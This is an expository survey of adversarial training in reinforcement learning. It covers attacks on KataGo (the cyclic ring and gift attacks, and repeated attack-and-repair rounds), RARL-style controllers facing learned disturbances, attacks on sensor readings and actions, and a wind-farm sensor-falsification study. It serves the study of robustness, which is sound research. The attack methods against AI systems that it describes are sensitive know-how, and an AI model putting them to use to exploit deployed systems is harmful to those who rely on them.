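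*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) alternated attack and repair in You Shall Not Pass, Pong, the strategy game StarCraft II and a simple game in which each player picks a number. Even after ten rounds, the policies had not settled in any of the four games. Iterated best response has the same problem in rock-paper-scissors.

Czempin and Gleave suspected that defenders had met too few kinds of opponent, so they trained a defender against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against the frozen defender and training the defender against the frozen opponents. They then trained new attackers against the finished defender for up to twice as long as the defender had trained.

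One of the two test games was Laser Tag, in which players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a self-play policy that had trained for 25 million. Against a defender trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many. But each of those opponents trained for as long as the defender, so this defence took 81 times as much computation as self-play.

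Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average. Attackers trained against self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked safer by the end. Czempin and Gleave think attacker training may simply be less stable against self-play policies. A real attacker could use the version saved at its best point, so the early successes matter more than the later decline.

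In the other game, Simple Push, two players compete to be near a target, and only one of them knows which of two landmarks it is. Attacks failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other meaningless symbols, which a perfect player would ignore. With 50 symbols, an attacker on the informed side scored almost twice as much as the defender's self-play partner had. Training against two opponents made the defender much more robust, and training against 16 was no better. New attackers then had to train for at least as long as the defender to outscore its usual opponents, and they gained little by training for twice as long. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a handful.

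### PATROL

Guo and colleagues designed PATROL to search for the equilibrium directly. It keeps K policies for each side and trains each one against whichever of the other side's K policies does best against it. At the end, it outputs the strongest policy for each side. The experiments used K = 2 and took about 1.8 times as long as self-play. In six games, including four contests between simulated robots, new attackers generally won less often against PATROL's policies than against self-play policies, although the difference was unclear in sumo between four-legged robots.

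On average, the new attackers also won less often than the PATROL defender's own training partner. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the defender has a guaranteed worst case, but an attacker that does worse than the partner is not a best response. In You Shall Not Pass, one PATROL policy beat its partner in 76% of games, so a best response to that partner wins at least 76%. These experiments therefore show that PATROL's policies are harder to attack than self-play policies, but not that they are close to an equilibrium.

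Guo and colleagues also prove that PATROL converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that one exists and that K is large enough for the stored policies to include a best response from the whole game. Storing two policies per side does not ensure the second condition. In one of the paper's test games, one player picks x to minimise x³ − 9x² − 2x³y² and the other picks y to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. PATROL converged to x = 6 and y = 0, where the payoff is −108. The paper lists this point as the equilibrium, but with the range as printed it is only a local solution, because the first player could lower the payoff to −147,500 by moving to x = −50.

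The guarantee does not cover turn-based games such as Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that PATROL also depends on having only two players with opposed interests, which limits its use when a third party can interfere.

### Training KataGo on hand-made positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which KataGo fails to stop its opponent from capturing a large ring of its stones. They chose Go as a favourable case for defence because the best programs are already far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to stop the attack.

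KataGo's developers had built one of these defences themselves. Since December 2022, they have started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions that contain such rings. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but the attacker began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later versions of KataGo.

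Their results depend heavily on how many visits KataGo's search uses, since a longer search is more likely to find the capture while KataGo can still prevent it. The December 2023 version needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human, while the attackers always used 600.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
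|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

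The share for the original attack is 10% here, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The gift attack was new. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently for nothing, and then needs to capture one stone back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture, which saves a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead. The input to KataGo's network includes the moves that this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack becomes much less effective when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits, probably because the damage is only a few moves away and a longer search finds it.

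In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attacks to the training data. By May, the retrained cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that makes a larger ring. It started from the attacker Wang and colleagues had used in May 2023 and took another 293 GPU-days (days on a single V100 graphics processor), compared with 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December version. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

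The lower compute requirement does not show that the repair made KataGo weaker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because of its long training schedule and because it happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. But if the repair did increase the compute needed for new attacks, the effect was too small to distinguish from such accidents.

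People could use some of these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the cyclic attack on the December version at 512 visits. He beat the same version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues' second defence used far more games against attackers. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. Each round had two steps:

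1. The defender trained until its win rate against the frozen attacker stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary playing strength.
2. The attacker trained against the new, frozen defender. In most rounds the defender searched very little at first, then doubled its visits whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

The defender soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. Finding new attacks took much longer. In the fourth round, the repair took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. Over all nine rounds, attack took 5,114 GPU-days and defence took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1.

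With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat every earlier attacker as well, probably because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. Each attacker also tended to beat the earlier defenders. A cross-play matrix of these policies therefore shows both sides improving, with no sign of cycling. Yet the final defender still lost many games to the ninth-round attacker, which no defender had trained against, and to two fresh attackers trained without access to the earlier defenders:

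| Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh, from an early version of the original attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Fresh, from an early version of the original attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Fresh, from the finished original attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
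| Fresh, from the finished original attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

These shares include the compute used to train the earlier attackers that each attacker started from. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total. Anyone who already had the original attacker could have reached the 91% result with another 211 GPU-days.

The fresh attackers searched slightly more than the defender did at 512 visits, but the extra search was not why they won. The attacker that scored 81% still won 13% of its games without any search, and the one that scored 91% did just as well with 64 visits as with 600.

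A win rate of 42% does not prove that the defender is exploitable in the strict sense, because a copy of the defender would win 50%. It is still remarkable, because the attacker's network has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the defender's and the attacker searched less than a hundredth as much. The 59% win rate at 4,096 visits implies an exploitability of at least 9 percentage points, and the 91% at 512 visits implies at least 41.

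The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they trained against, which made those defenders look safe. But the ninth attacker beat all nine defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had probably got stuck during training. A developer who stopped after the eighth round would have had a defender that usually beat every attacker trained so far, and no way of knowing that a ninth attacker could beat it.

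Tseng and colleagues stopped after nine rounds because they had used up their computing budget, while new attacks were still succeeding. A tenth defender would probably have learned to beat the ninth attacker quickly, as every earlier defender had with its own attacker. Nobody knows whether a new attacker would ever fail, or how many more rounds that would take.

### Why the repairs did not carry over

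All nine attackers used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the attacker's stones inside them. A person would see these as small variations on one trick, but the defenders had to learn to handle them almost one at a time. Even the fresh attacker, which started from an early version that did not yet use rings, learned to make them. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, agreed that this was still a cyclic attack.

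The network's design was one possible cause of the weakness. KataGo and the other vulnerable Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

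With 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. After another 409 GPU-days of training, a new version of that attacker won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, so the attack took a lot of compute compared with the defence. The same attacker also easily beat a small convolutional network trained in the same way, so it was not exploiting something peculiar to transformers.

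Tseng and colleagues also built a ring on an 11×11 board, where distances are short. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly dropped to 2%. A slightly deeper network is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, although a much deeper one or a different design might. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

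Self-play is the main remaining suspected cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may almost never encounter a ring. The transformer's one loss to a professional supports this. It misplayed a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, which early versions of KataGo also misplayed until the developers added positions from it by hand, and the transformer had trained without those positions. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as self-play made it stronger. This evidence is indirect, since Tseng and colleagues did not train a strong Go program without self-play for comparison.

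Another possibility is that the defenders trained against too few attacks. Every defender learned to beat the attacks it trained on, so a large enough collection might cover the whole family. Tseng and colleagues played all the defenders against the cyclic attacker from the December 2023 experiment, which none of them had trained against. The defenders improved against it for the first four rounds and then stopped. This suggests that more rounds of the same kind would not be enough, and that a better collection would probably need more varied attacks.

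### Whether the defence helped

Repair made attacks much harder when the defender searched a lot. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired KataGo, while the two fresh attackers won 4% and 5% against the final defender and had stopped improving. This could matter in practice because, as Czempin and Gleave note, developers can make long attacks harder by limiting how often outsiders play against a system.

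Repair gave less protection at low search settings. After 500 GPU-days, the fresh attacker that started from an early version was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the unrepaired program. The defence also reduced playing strength somewhat, although the final defender is still superhuman. The unrepaired KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits.

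The fresh attackers' lack of progress also does not show that the defender is safe at high search settings. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches. The ninth-round attacker has such a strategy against the final defender, even though it never trained against more than 512 visits. An attacker's success also depends on its starting point. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from a copy of KataGo, its win rate did not change in 50 million training steps.

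Tseng and colleagues propose several other defences but have not tested them. Because finding attacks took most of the computation, they suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less of it. They also suggest training with PSRO or with the regularised method that DeepMind used for Stratego, which they hope would discover cyclic attacks without help. Another option is to keep updating the defender after release, while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that they no longer have the fixed target that all these attacks depend on.

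It is unclear whether current Go programs are still vulnerable. The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger versions with a larger network, which the team did not test because it would have had to change its attack software. No later study appears to have trained a new attacker against these versions. Both of the earlier versions that Tseng and colleagues attacked had learned to beat the original attacker but lost to new ones, so beating known attackers would not show that the newer versions are safe.

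## Training a controller against an adversary that disturbs it

A controller for a walking robot rarely faces an opponent, but it must handle gusts of wind, worn joints and slippery floors that its simulator left out. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which treats all such differences between the simulator and reality as forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground. A controller that withstands the worst pushes an attacker can find should also withstand many errors in the simulator. Most later work in this area extends RARL or tries to repair it.

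### How the original method works

The controller and the attacker are separate neural networks. At every time step, both observe the state of the simulated robot. The controller sets the forces at the joints, while the attacker pushes on points of the body that the researchers have chosen, up to a maximum force. The controller earns the task's reward and the attacker earns its negative. They train in turns:

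1. Start both networks with random weights.
2. Freeze the attacker and improve the controller for a set number of updates, each based on a new batch of simulated episodes.
3. Freeze the controller and improve the attacker in the same way.
4. Return to step 2, until training converges or the planned number of rounds is over.

This is iterated best response with unfinished responses, so nothing guarantees that it reaches an equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues tried it on five simulated machines, training 50 controllers for each. These are the scores of the best controllers with no disturbance:

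| Task | Where the attacker pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing on a cart | Middle of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Middle of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker (two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best controllers of each kind were about equally good, but the average RARL controller did better than the average ordinary one on the four harder tasks. To test robustness, the team froze each controller and trained a new attacker against it. The RARL controllers kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones, and they also handled changes in mass and friction better. The ordinary controllers had been trained without an attacker, so the comparison does not show how close RARL came to the best possible guarantee.

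The attackers learned tactics that make physical sense. When the pole was tilting, the attacker pushed it further. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the attacker pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay underneath. The attacker pushed the hopper sideways when it was in mid-air and upwards when it was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

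### Controllers that withstand only their own attacker

A controller that does well against the attacker it trained with can do badly against other attackers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained controllers in separate runs, each with one attacker. The attacker added its output to the controller's actions, and that output was limited to a quarter of the controller's own range. When they swapped the attackers between runs, every controller scored well against its own attacker and very badly against the others.

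Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes sides. To prevent this, the attacker would have to pick a side at random at the start of each walk and keep to it. Standard networks cannot do this because they either always choose the same side or add fresh noise at every step, which mostly cancels out.

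Their remedy is to train several attackers and pick one at random for each episode. Controllers trained with three attackers also performed well against attackers from other training runs. On the hopper, the team then tested controllers under eight unfamiliar combinations of friction. The average score was 472 after ordinary training, 913 after training with one attacker and 1,598 with three. Domain randomisation, which varies the robot's mass and friction at random during training, scored 1,636, but it was given the expected range of friction in advance. On the half-cheetah, domain randomisation scored 3,656, compared with 5,592 for ordinary training and 6,406 for training with five attackers. On a four-legged robot, the number of attackers made little difference.

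*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also trains controllers against a group of attackers. It went beyond swapping attackers by training new ones against each frozen controller, from ten random seeds. Controllers trained by RARL with one attacker performed fairly well under random noise, but those trained against a group did better against the new attackers.

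### A game simple enough to solve

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied alternating training where they could calculate the right answer. The system they used is linear, and the cost is quadratic:

next state = Ax + Bu + Cw

cost per step = xᵀQx + uᵀR_u u − wᵀR_w w

Here x is the state, u the controller's action and w the disturbance. The controller minimises the total cost over all future steps and the attacker maximises it. The last term penalises the attacker's disturbances, replacing RARL's cap on their force. Under standard conditions, this game has an equilibrium in which both players follow linear rules, and the controller's rule also withstands nonlinear attacks.

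The smallest example has a single number as its state, such as a cart's distance from its target:

next x = x + u + w

cost per step = x² + u² − 4w²

Suppose the controller uses the rule u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1. If the attacker applies a constant push w, the cart drifts until the correction balances the push, at x = w/k. From then on, each step costs

(1 + k²)w²/k² − 4w²

This is positive if (1 + k²)/k² is above 4, which happens when k is below about 0.58. The attacker then gains on every step and can raise the total cost without limit. A constant push is the most efficient attack for these values of k, so no attack can do this when k is above 0.58.

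The table shows total costs as multiples of the squared starting distance:

| k | (1 + k²)/k² | Cost with no attacker | Cost against the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.67 | Unlimited |
| 0.60 | 3.78 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 0.62 (best without an attacker) | 3.62 | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| 0.76 (equilibrium) | 2.74 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without an attacker, the controllers with k = 0.5 and k = 0.76 have the same cost to two decimal places, so ordinary testing could not distinguish the dangerous one from the safest. Compared with the controller that performs best in normal conditions, the equilibrium controller has a cost about 3% higher in those conditions and about 8% lower under attack.

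### How taking turns can destabilise the system

Suppose alternating training starts at k = 0.5, and the attacker learns a rule of the form w = lx. Each step then multiplies x by 0.5 + l. The total cost is 1.67 when l is 0, 3.2 when l is 0.4 and 14.6 when l is 0.49. Because each increase in l raises the total cost, the attacker's updates push l up to 0.5, where x stops shrinking. Above 0.5, x grows forever. The attacker therefore has no best response for the controller to train against, and the alternating training cannot converge. Zhang, Hu and Başar demonstrate this failure on a similar system, which the attacker destabilises even with extremely small learning steps.

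Starting with a safer controller does not always help. In another of their runs, the system was

next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

with a cost of x² + u² − 2.07w². The controller started with u = 6.6x, against which the attacker's gains are limited. The attacker trained until it reached its best response, w = 2.56x, and the controller then trained against that frozen rule. But under this rule the attacker pays about 13.6x² per step for its pushes, while the controller can let the system approach instability at a cost of only about 9.5x². The larger x grows, the more the attacker overpays. The controller therefore lowered its total cost without limit by making the system unstable.

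Both failures come from where training starts and how far each side moves before the other responds. Neither is a case of training settling at a stationary point that isn't an equilibrium, because this game has no such points.

The second failure also depends on penalizing the attacker for its pushes, which RARL does not do. RARL's cap on the force would also limit the damage in the first example, since a push of at most 1 could not hold the cart more than 2 from its target when k is 0.5. A capped push may still end the episode if the robot can fall over.

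### The double-loop remedy

Zhang, Hu and Başar propose an algorithm in which the attacker finishes learning before the controller makes each small move:

1. Start with a controller that keeps the system stable and against which the attacker's gains are limited. In the small example, this means k between about 0.58 and 1.21.
2. Freeze the controller. Start the attacker from a stabilising rule, such as no push at all, and train it until it reaches its best response.
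3. Take one small step that improves the controller against this attacker.
4. Return to step 2.

They prove that if the steps are small enough, every intermediate controller also meets the condition in step 1, and the controllers converge to the equilibrium. After N controller steps, the error is at most proportional to 1/N. In the small example, starting from k = 0.6 and using the largest step the theorem allows gives 0.80, 0.767 and 0.760, close to the equilibrium at 0.758. Full alternation also happens to converge from the same start, but it overshoots, giving 0.85, 0.71 and 0.78.

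The team finds a suitable starting point by measuring how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance and adjusting the controller until this gain is low enough. After this adjustment, the run that had failed from a bad start converged, even when the controller and adversary each took one step at a time. Other experiments with partly trained adversaries failed despite a good start, so it also matters that the inner loop trains the adversary fully.

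The remedy takes a lot of compute for neural networks, because each update to the controller requires a fully trained attacker. The proof also assumes that the attacker finds its best response, which reinforcement learning cannot guarantee.

### Constraining stability directly

Control engineers can certify a system by tracking a quantity that behaves like stored energy. In the small example with k = 0.6, let the stored energy be 2x². Whatever the attacker does, one step changes it by

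change in energy = 4w² − 1.36x² − 2(w − 0.4x)²

The last term is never positive, so the energy rises by at most 4w² − 1.36x², which is the negative of the step's cost. Summed over all steps, the total cost therefore can't exceed the starting energy, 2x². The two are equal only when the attacker plays its best response, w = 0.4x. The bound on the energy is a dissipation inequality, and it holds for every possible attacker, including ones nobody has trained. No such energy function exists for k = 0.5.

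Zhai and colleagues added a dissipation constraint to RARL in 2022. Lee and Lee (2026) review such methods in *Taming the Adversary* and say that the constraints require extra tuning and computation. For a robot with a neural-network controller, checking the dissipation inequality at every state is usually impractical, and checking only sampled states does not guarantee that it holds at the others.

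### Limiting how hard the attacker pushes

Curricula start with a weak attacker and strengthen it as the controller improves. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), from 2022, raises the attacker's strength on a hand-set schedule. QARL, from 2024, instead starts with an attacker that acts partly at random, as in a quantal response equilibrium, and makes it more rational by lowering its temperature.

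Lee and Lee use no schedule. Their method, CoDRA, scores the contest by a ratio:

total cost to the controller / total squared disturbance

The controller lowers this ratio and the attacker raises it. The update uses the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the attacker's incentive into a difference:

(slope of cost) / cost − (slope of squared disturbance) / (squared disturbance)

The attacker therefore gains from a harder push only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared disturbance. The controller's update has the same direction as in RARL. In the small example, a constant push of any size gives a long-run ratio of (1 + k²)/k², so the attacker gains nothing by pushing harder. The worst ratio is lowest at k = 1, where the cost in normal conditions is 24% above the minimum, so a controller chosen only for this ratio would be too cautious. CoDRA calculates the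 ratio for its current attacker, not the worst possible one, and Lee and Lee claim no formal guarantee.

CoDRA was tested on two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, it had the lowest cost at every force tested. With a steady sideways force of 4, its cost was 2.63 and it fell in 8% of episodes. RARL had the next lowest cost, 5.13, and all the other methods fell in at least 54% of episodes. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, the gap narrowed. CoDRA's cost was 7.29, the next lowest was 8.01, and CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes.

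On a single pendulum, which is easier to balance, CoDRA did worse than RARL both without a disturbance (1.91 versus 0.59) and at a force of 6 (34.1 versus 28.5). Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the attacker helps most where an unregulated attacker would do the most damage.

CoDRA's controllers were tested with constant forces and altered masses, after all the learned attackers had been removed, so it is unknown how they would do against a newly trained attacker. On the double pendulum, the ordinarily trained controllers had about 30 times CoDRA's cost in undisturbed conditions, even though ordinary training directly minimises that cost. They had clearly not finished learning the task, so part of CoDRA's lead may come from easier learning rather than robustness.

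### Changing what the attacker and controller learn from

An attacker that knocks the robot over in the first second of every episode teaches the controller little about walking. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, address this by making the attacker ease off when the robot is already in trouble. In their method, RACER, the attacker earns

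−(controller's reward + R(s))

where R(s) measures the danger in state s. For the walker, the danger rises when the torso drops below a set height, leans too far or moves too fast. Since R(s) is subtracted from its reward, the attacker gains less by keeping the robot in dangerous states. In a test on the walker, this produced higher rewards than ignoring the danger, while an attacker that pushed harder in dangerous states destabilised training.

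RACER also changes how the controller estimates future reward. The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains two networks to predict future reward and uses the lower prediction, because a single network tends to overestimate it. Under attack, the two predictions can drift far apart, and the lower one then becomes much too low. RACER adds a small penalty on the squared difference between them, scaled by the typical size of the predictions.

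Wu and colleagues froze each finished controller and trained an attacker further against it. The table shows average rewards and standard deviations over five training runs:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, tested without an attacker | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 |
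| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but its lead over the next best method is smaller than the variation between runs. With only five runs, none of the individual leads is convincing. The table also leaves out how an ordinary SAC controller does under attack, which would show most clearly what adversarial training achieves. CAT's attackers acted through the controller's own joints instead of pushing on the body, so its scores may not be comparable with the others.

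The danger term also means that the game is no longer zero-sum. Even if training reached an equilibrium, the controller would be safe only against attackers that hold back when it stumbles. A gust of wind does not weaken at that moment, so the test with a hostile attacker is essential for RACER.

### False sensor readings

Training can collapse when an adversary attacks the controller's observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, an ordinary hopper controller scored 3,168 in normal conditions. When the researchers attacked half of the training steps, the score in normal conditions fell to 174, and when they attacked all of them it fell to 6. A controller trained with a penalty for changing its action when its observations change slightly scored 3,704 in normal conditions and at least 1,224 under every attack in the paper.

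Those attacks followed fixed procedures, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train attackers against finished hopper controllers. These attackers lowered the score of the controller trained with the smoothness penalty to 1,076. The researchers also alternated between training the attacker and the controller, as in RARL. The resulting controller scored 976 under the learned attack, compared with 636 after ordinary training, but its score without an attack dropped to 2,559. Giving the controller a memory of earlier readings and adding the smoothness penalty raised the scores to 1,772 under attack and 3,291 without one.

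Alternation also needs extra simulated experience for the attacker. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. The attacker's expected reward is the negative of the controller's, so the controller's own estimate of future reward can be used to find the false readings that would reduce its reward most. One version of their method, VALT, uses gradients to search for the worst reading and mixes it with random ones. Another version trains a network to produce harmful readings.

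They attacked each finished controller in eight ways, including with four learned attackers. The table gives the normal score, then the lowest score under any attack:

| Training method | Half-cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with the smoothness penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| Alternation with a learned attacker | 7,487 / 1,823 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 6,351 / −354 |
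| VALT with a search | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT with a network | 5,881 / 3,584 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

Alternation did worse under attack than the simple smoothness penalty on all three robots, although it used several times as much simulated experience. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the two learners are hard to keep in balance. The effect of robustness on normal performance also varied by robot. The most robust controller for the half-cheetah lost 45% of its normal score, while the most robust one for the four-legged robot lost none.

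Learned attackers were not always the strongest. They found the worst weakness of the ordinary half-cheetah controller, but they lowered the most robust controller's reward only to 5,216, while an attack that followed the gradient of that controller's own reward estimates lowered it to 4,647. Testing with newly trained attackers alone would have overstated this controller's safety, so testers should also run attacks that use the controller's internals when they have access to them.

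### Altered actions

An attacker can also alter the controller's commands on their way to the motors. In one standard set-up, it adds a small amount to each command, and in another it sometimes replaces the command altogether. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, compared joint training in these set-ups with a method that has no separate attacker. Their method trains an extra network to predict future reward on the assumption that someone will alter every later action in the most harmful way:

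Q(s, a) = reward + γ × average over next states of [min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)]

Here γ discounts later rewards, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and δ is an alteration within the allowed limit. The controller learns from both this pessimistic estimate and an ordinary one. When the two estimates lead to conflicting changes in the controller, the method removes the conflicting part of each change.

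The table gives normal scores, then scores under the strongest attack. "Ordinary" is TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control:

| Robot | Ordinary | Trained with an attacker | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Walker | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
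| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |

On two of the robots, training with an attacker removed most of the controller's normal performance and also left it weaker under attack. Lee and Lee saw a similar loss on the single pendulum, where the same two set-ups raised the cost in normal conditions from 0.61 to 4.24 with one and 8.17 with the other.

The strongest attack in this table adapts to the finished controller, because it uses a new pessimistic estimate that Nie and colleagues trained for each frozen controller. But the defence relies on the same kind of estimate, so any harmful alteration that such estimates tend to miss could go undetected in both training and testing.

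## Tests on wind farms, aircraft, walking robots and other machines

The pendulums and running robots in those experiments are standard test problems. Researchers have also trained attackers against controllers for wind farms, aircraft, power grids and real walking robots. Most of these studies found serious failures, and several repaired the controller afterwards. Few then trained a new attacker against the repaired controller, and even fewer tested the repaired controller outside a simulator.

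### Three schedules on one wind farm

A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower air, so another turbine standing in that wake produces less power. A central controller can turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind, which reduces that turbine's power but pushes its wake to one side. If the rear turbine gains more than the front one loses, the farm produces more power. The controller relies on sensors to choose each turbine's yaw offset, which is the angle between the turbine and the wind.

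In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, published in April 2026, Quick and colleagues let an attacker falsify those sensors. They simulated two turbines in a line, seven rotor diameters apart, with a wind of 6 to 7 metres per second blowing almost straight along it. Every ten seconds the controller reads each turbine's wind speed, wind direction, yaw offset and power, together with the ten previous readings, and adjusts the yaw offsets. Its reward is

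(farm's power / power of the same farm without steering) − 1

A reward of 0 therefore means that steering gains nothing, and a negative reward means the farm would produce more with the controller switched off.

The attacker observes the true values, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. It can add an error of up to 4 metres per second to the wind speed, 10° to the wind direction, 20° to the yaw offset and 0.5 megawatts to the power. Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so it takes at least 100 seconds to reach the limit. Some of these limits are generous, since 4 metres per second is more than half the true wind speed.

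The team compared three training schedules, each in rounds of 250,000 steps:

- Latest opponent, which the paper calls Arms Race. This is iterated best response.
- All past opponents, which it calls Synthetic Self Play. Each new controller trains against a mixture of every earlier attacker and ordinary sensor noise, all with equal probability, much as in fictitious play.
- Simultaneous training of two separate networks, which it calls Self-Play.

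For comparison, they trained a controller on ordinary noise alone. The noise was a constant error in each episode, within the attacker's limits, plus small random errors in wind speed and direction.

### Forgetting and a plateau

Under the latest-opponent schedule, controllers generally got worse at operating with correct readings over the rounds. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new conditions overwrites what a network learned about old ones. Performance with correct readings was lowest in round 4 and rose again after round 6, but the round 9 controller could also no longer operate normally. The round 6 controller could no longer handle ordinary noise. Attackers consistently dominated the controllers they had trained against, and few controllers did better against a broad range of attackers than not steering at all.

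Training against all past opponents gave the best results in nearly every round, both with correct readings and with ordinary noise. After round 8, however, these controllers also lost the ability to operate with correct readings, possibly because the share of episodes with ordinary noise shrinks as attackers accumulate and had fallen to roughly a tenth by then.

Under simultaneous training, the controller did worse in normal conditions after the first round, then recovered slowly and kept its performance. But its contest with the attacker levelled off with the attacker dominant. Quick and colleagues interpret this plateau as convergence. They think the other two schedules had not converged, and that probably none of the three ever will.

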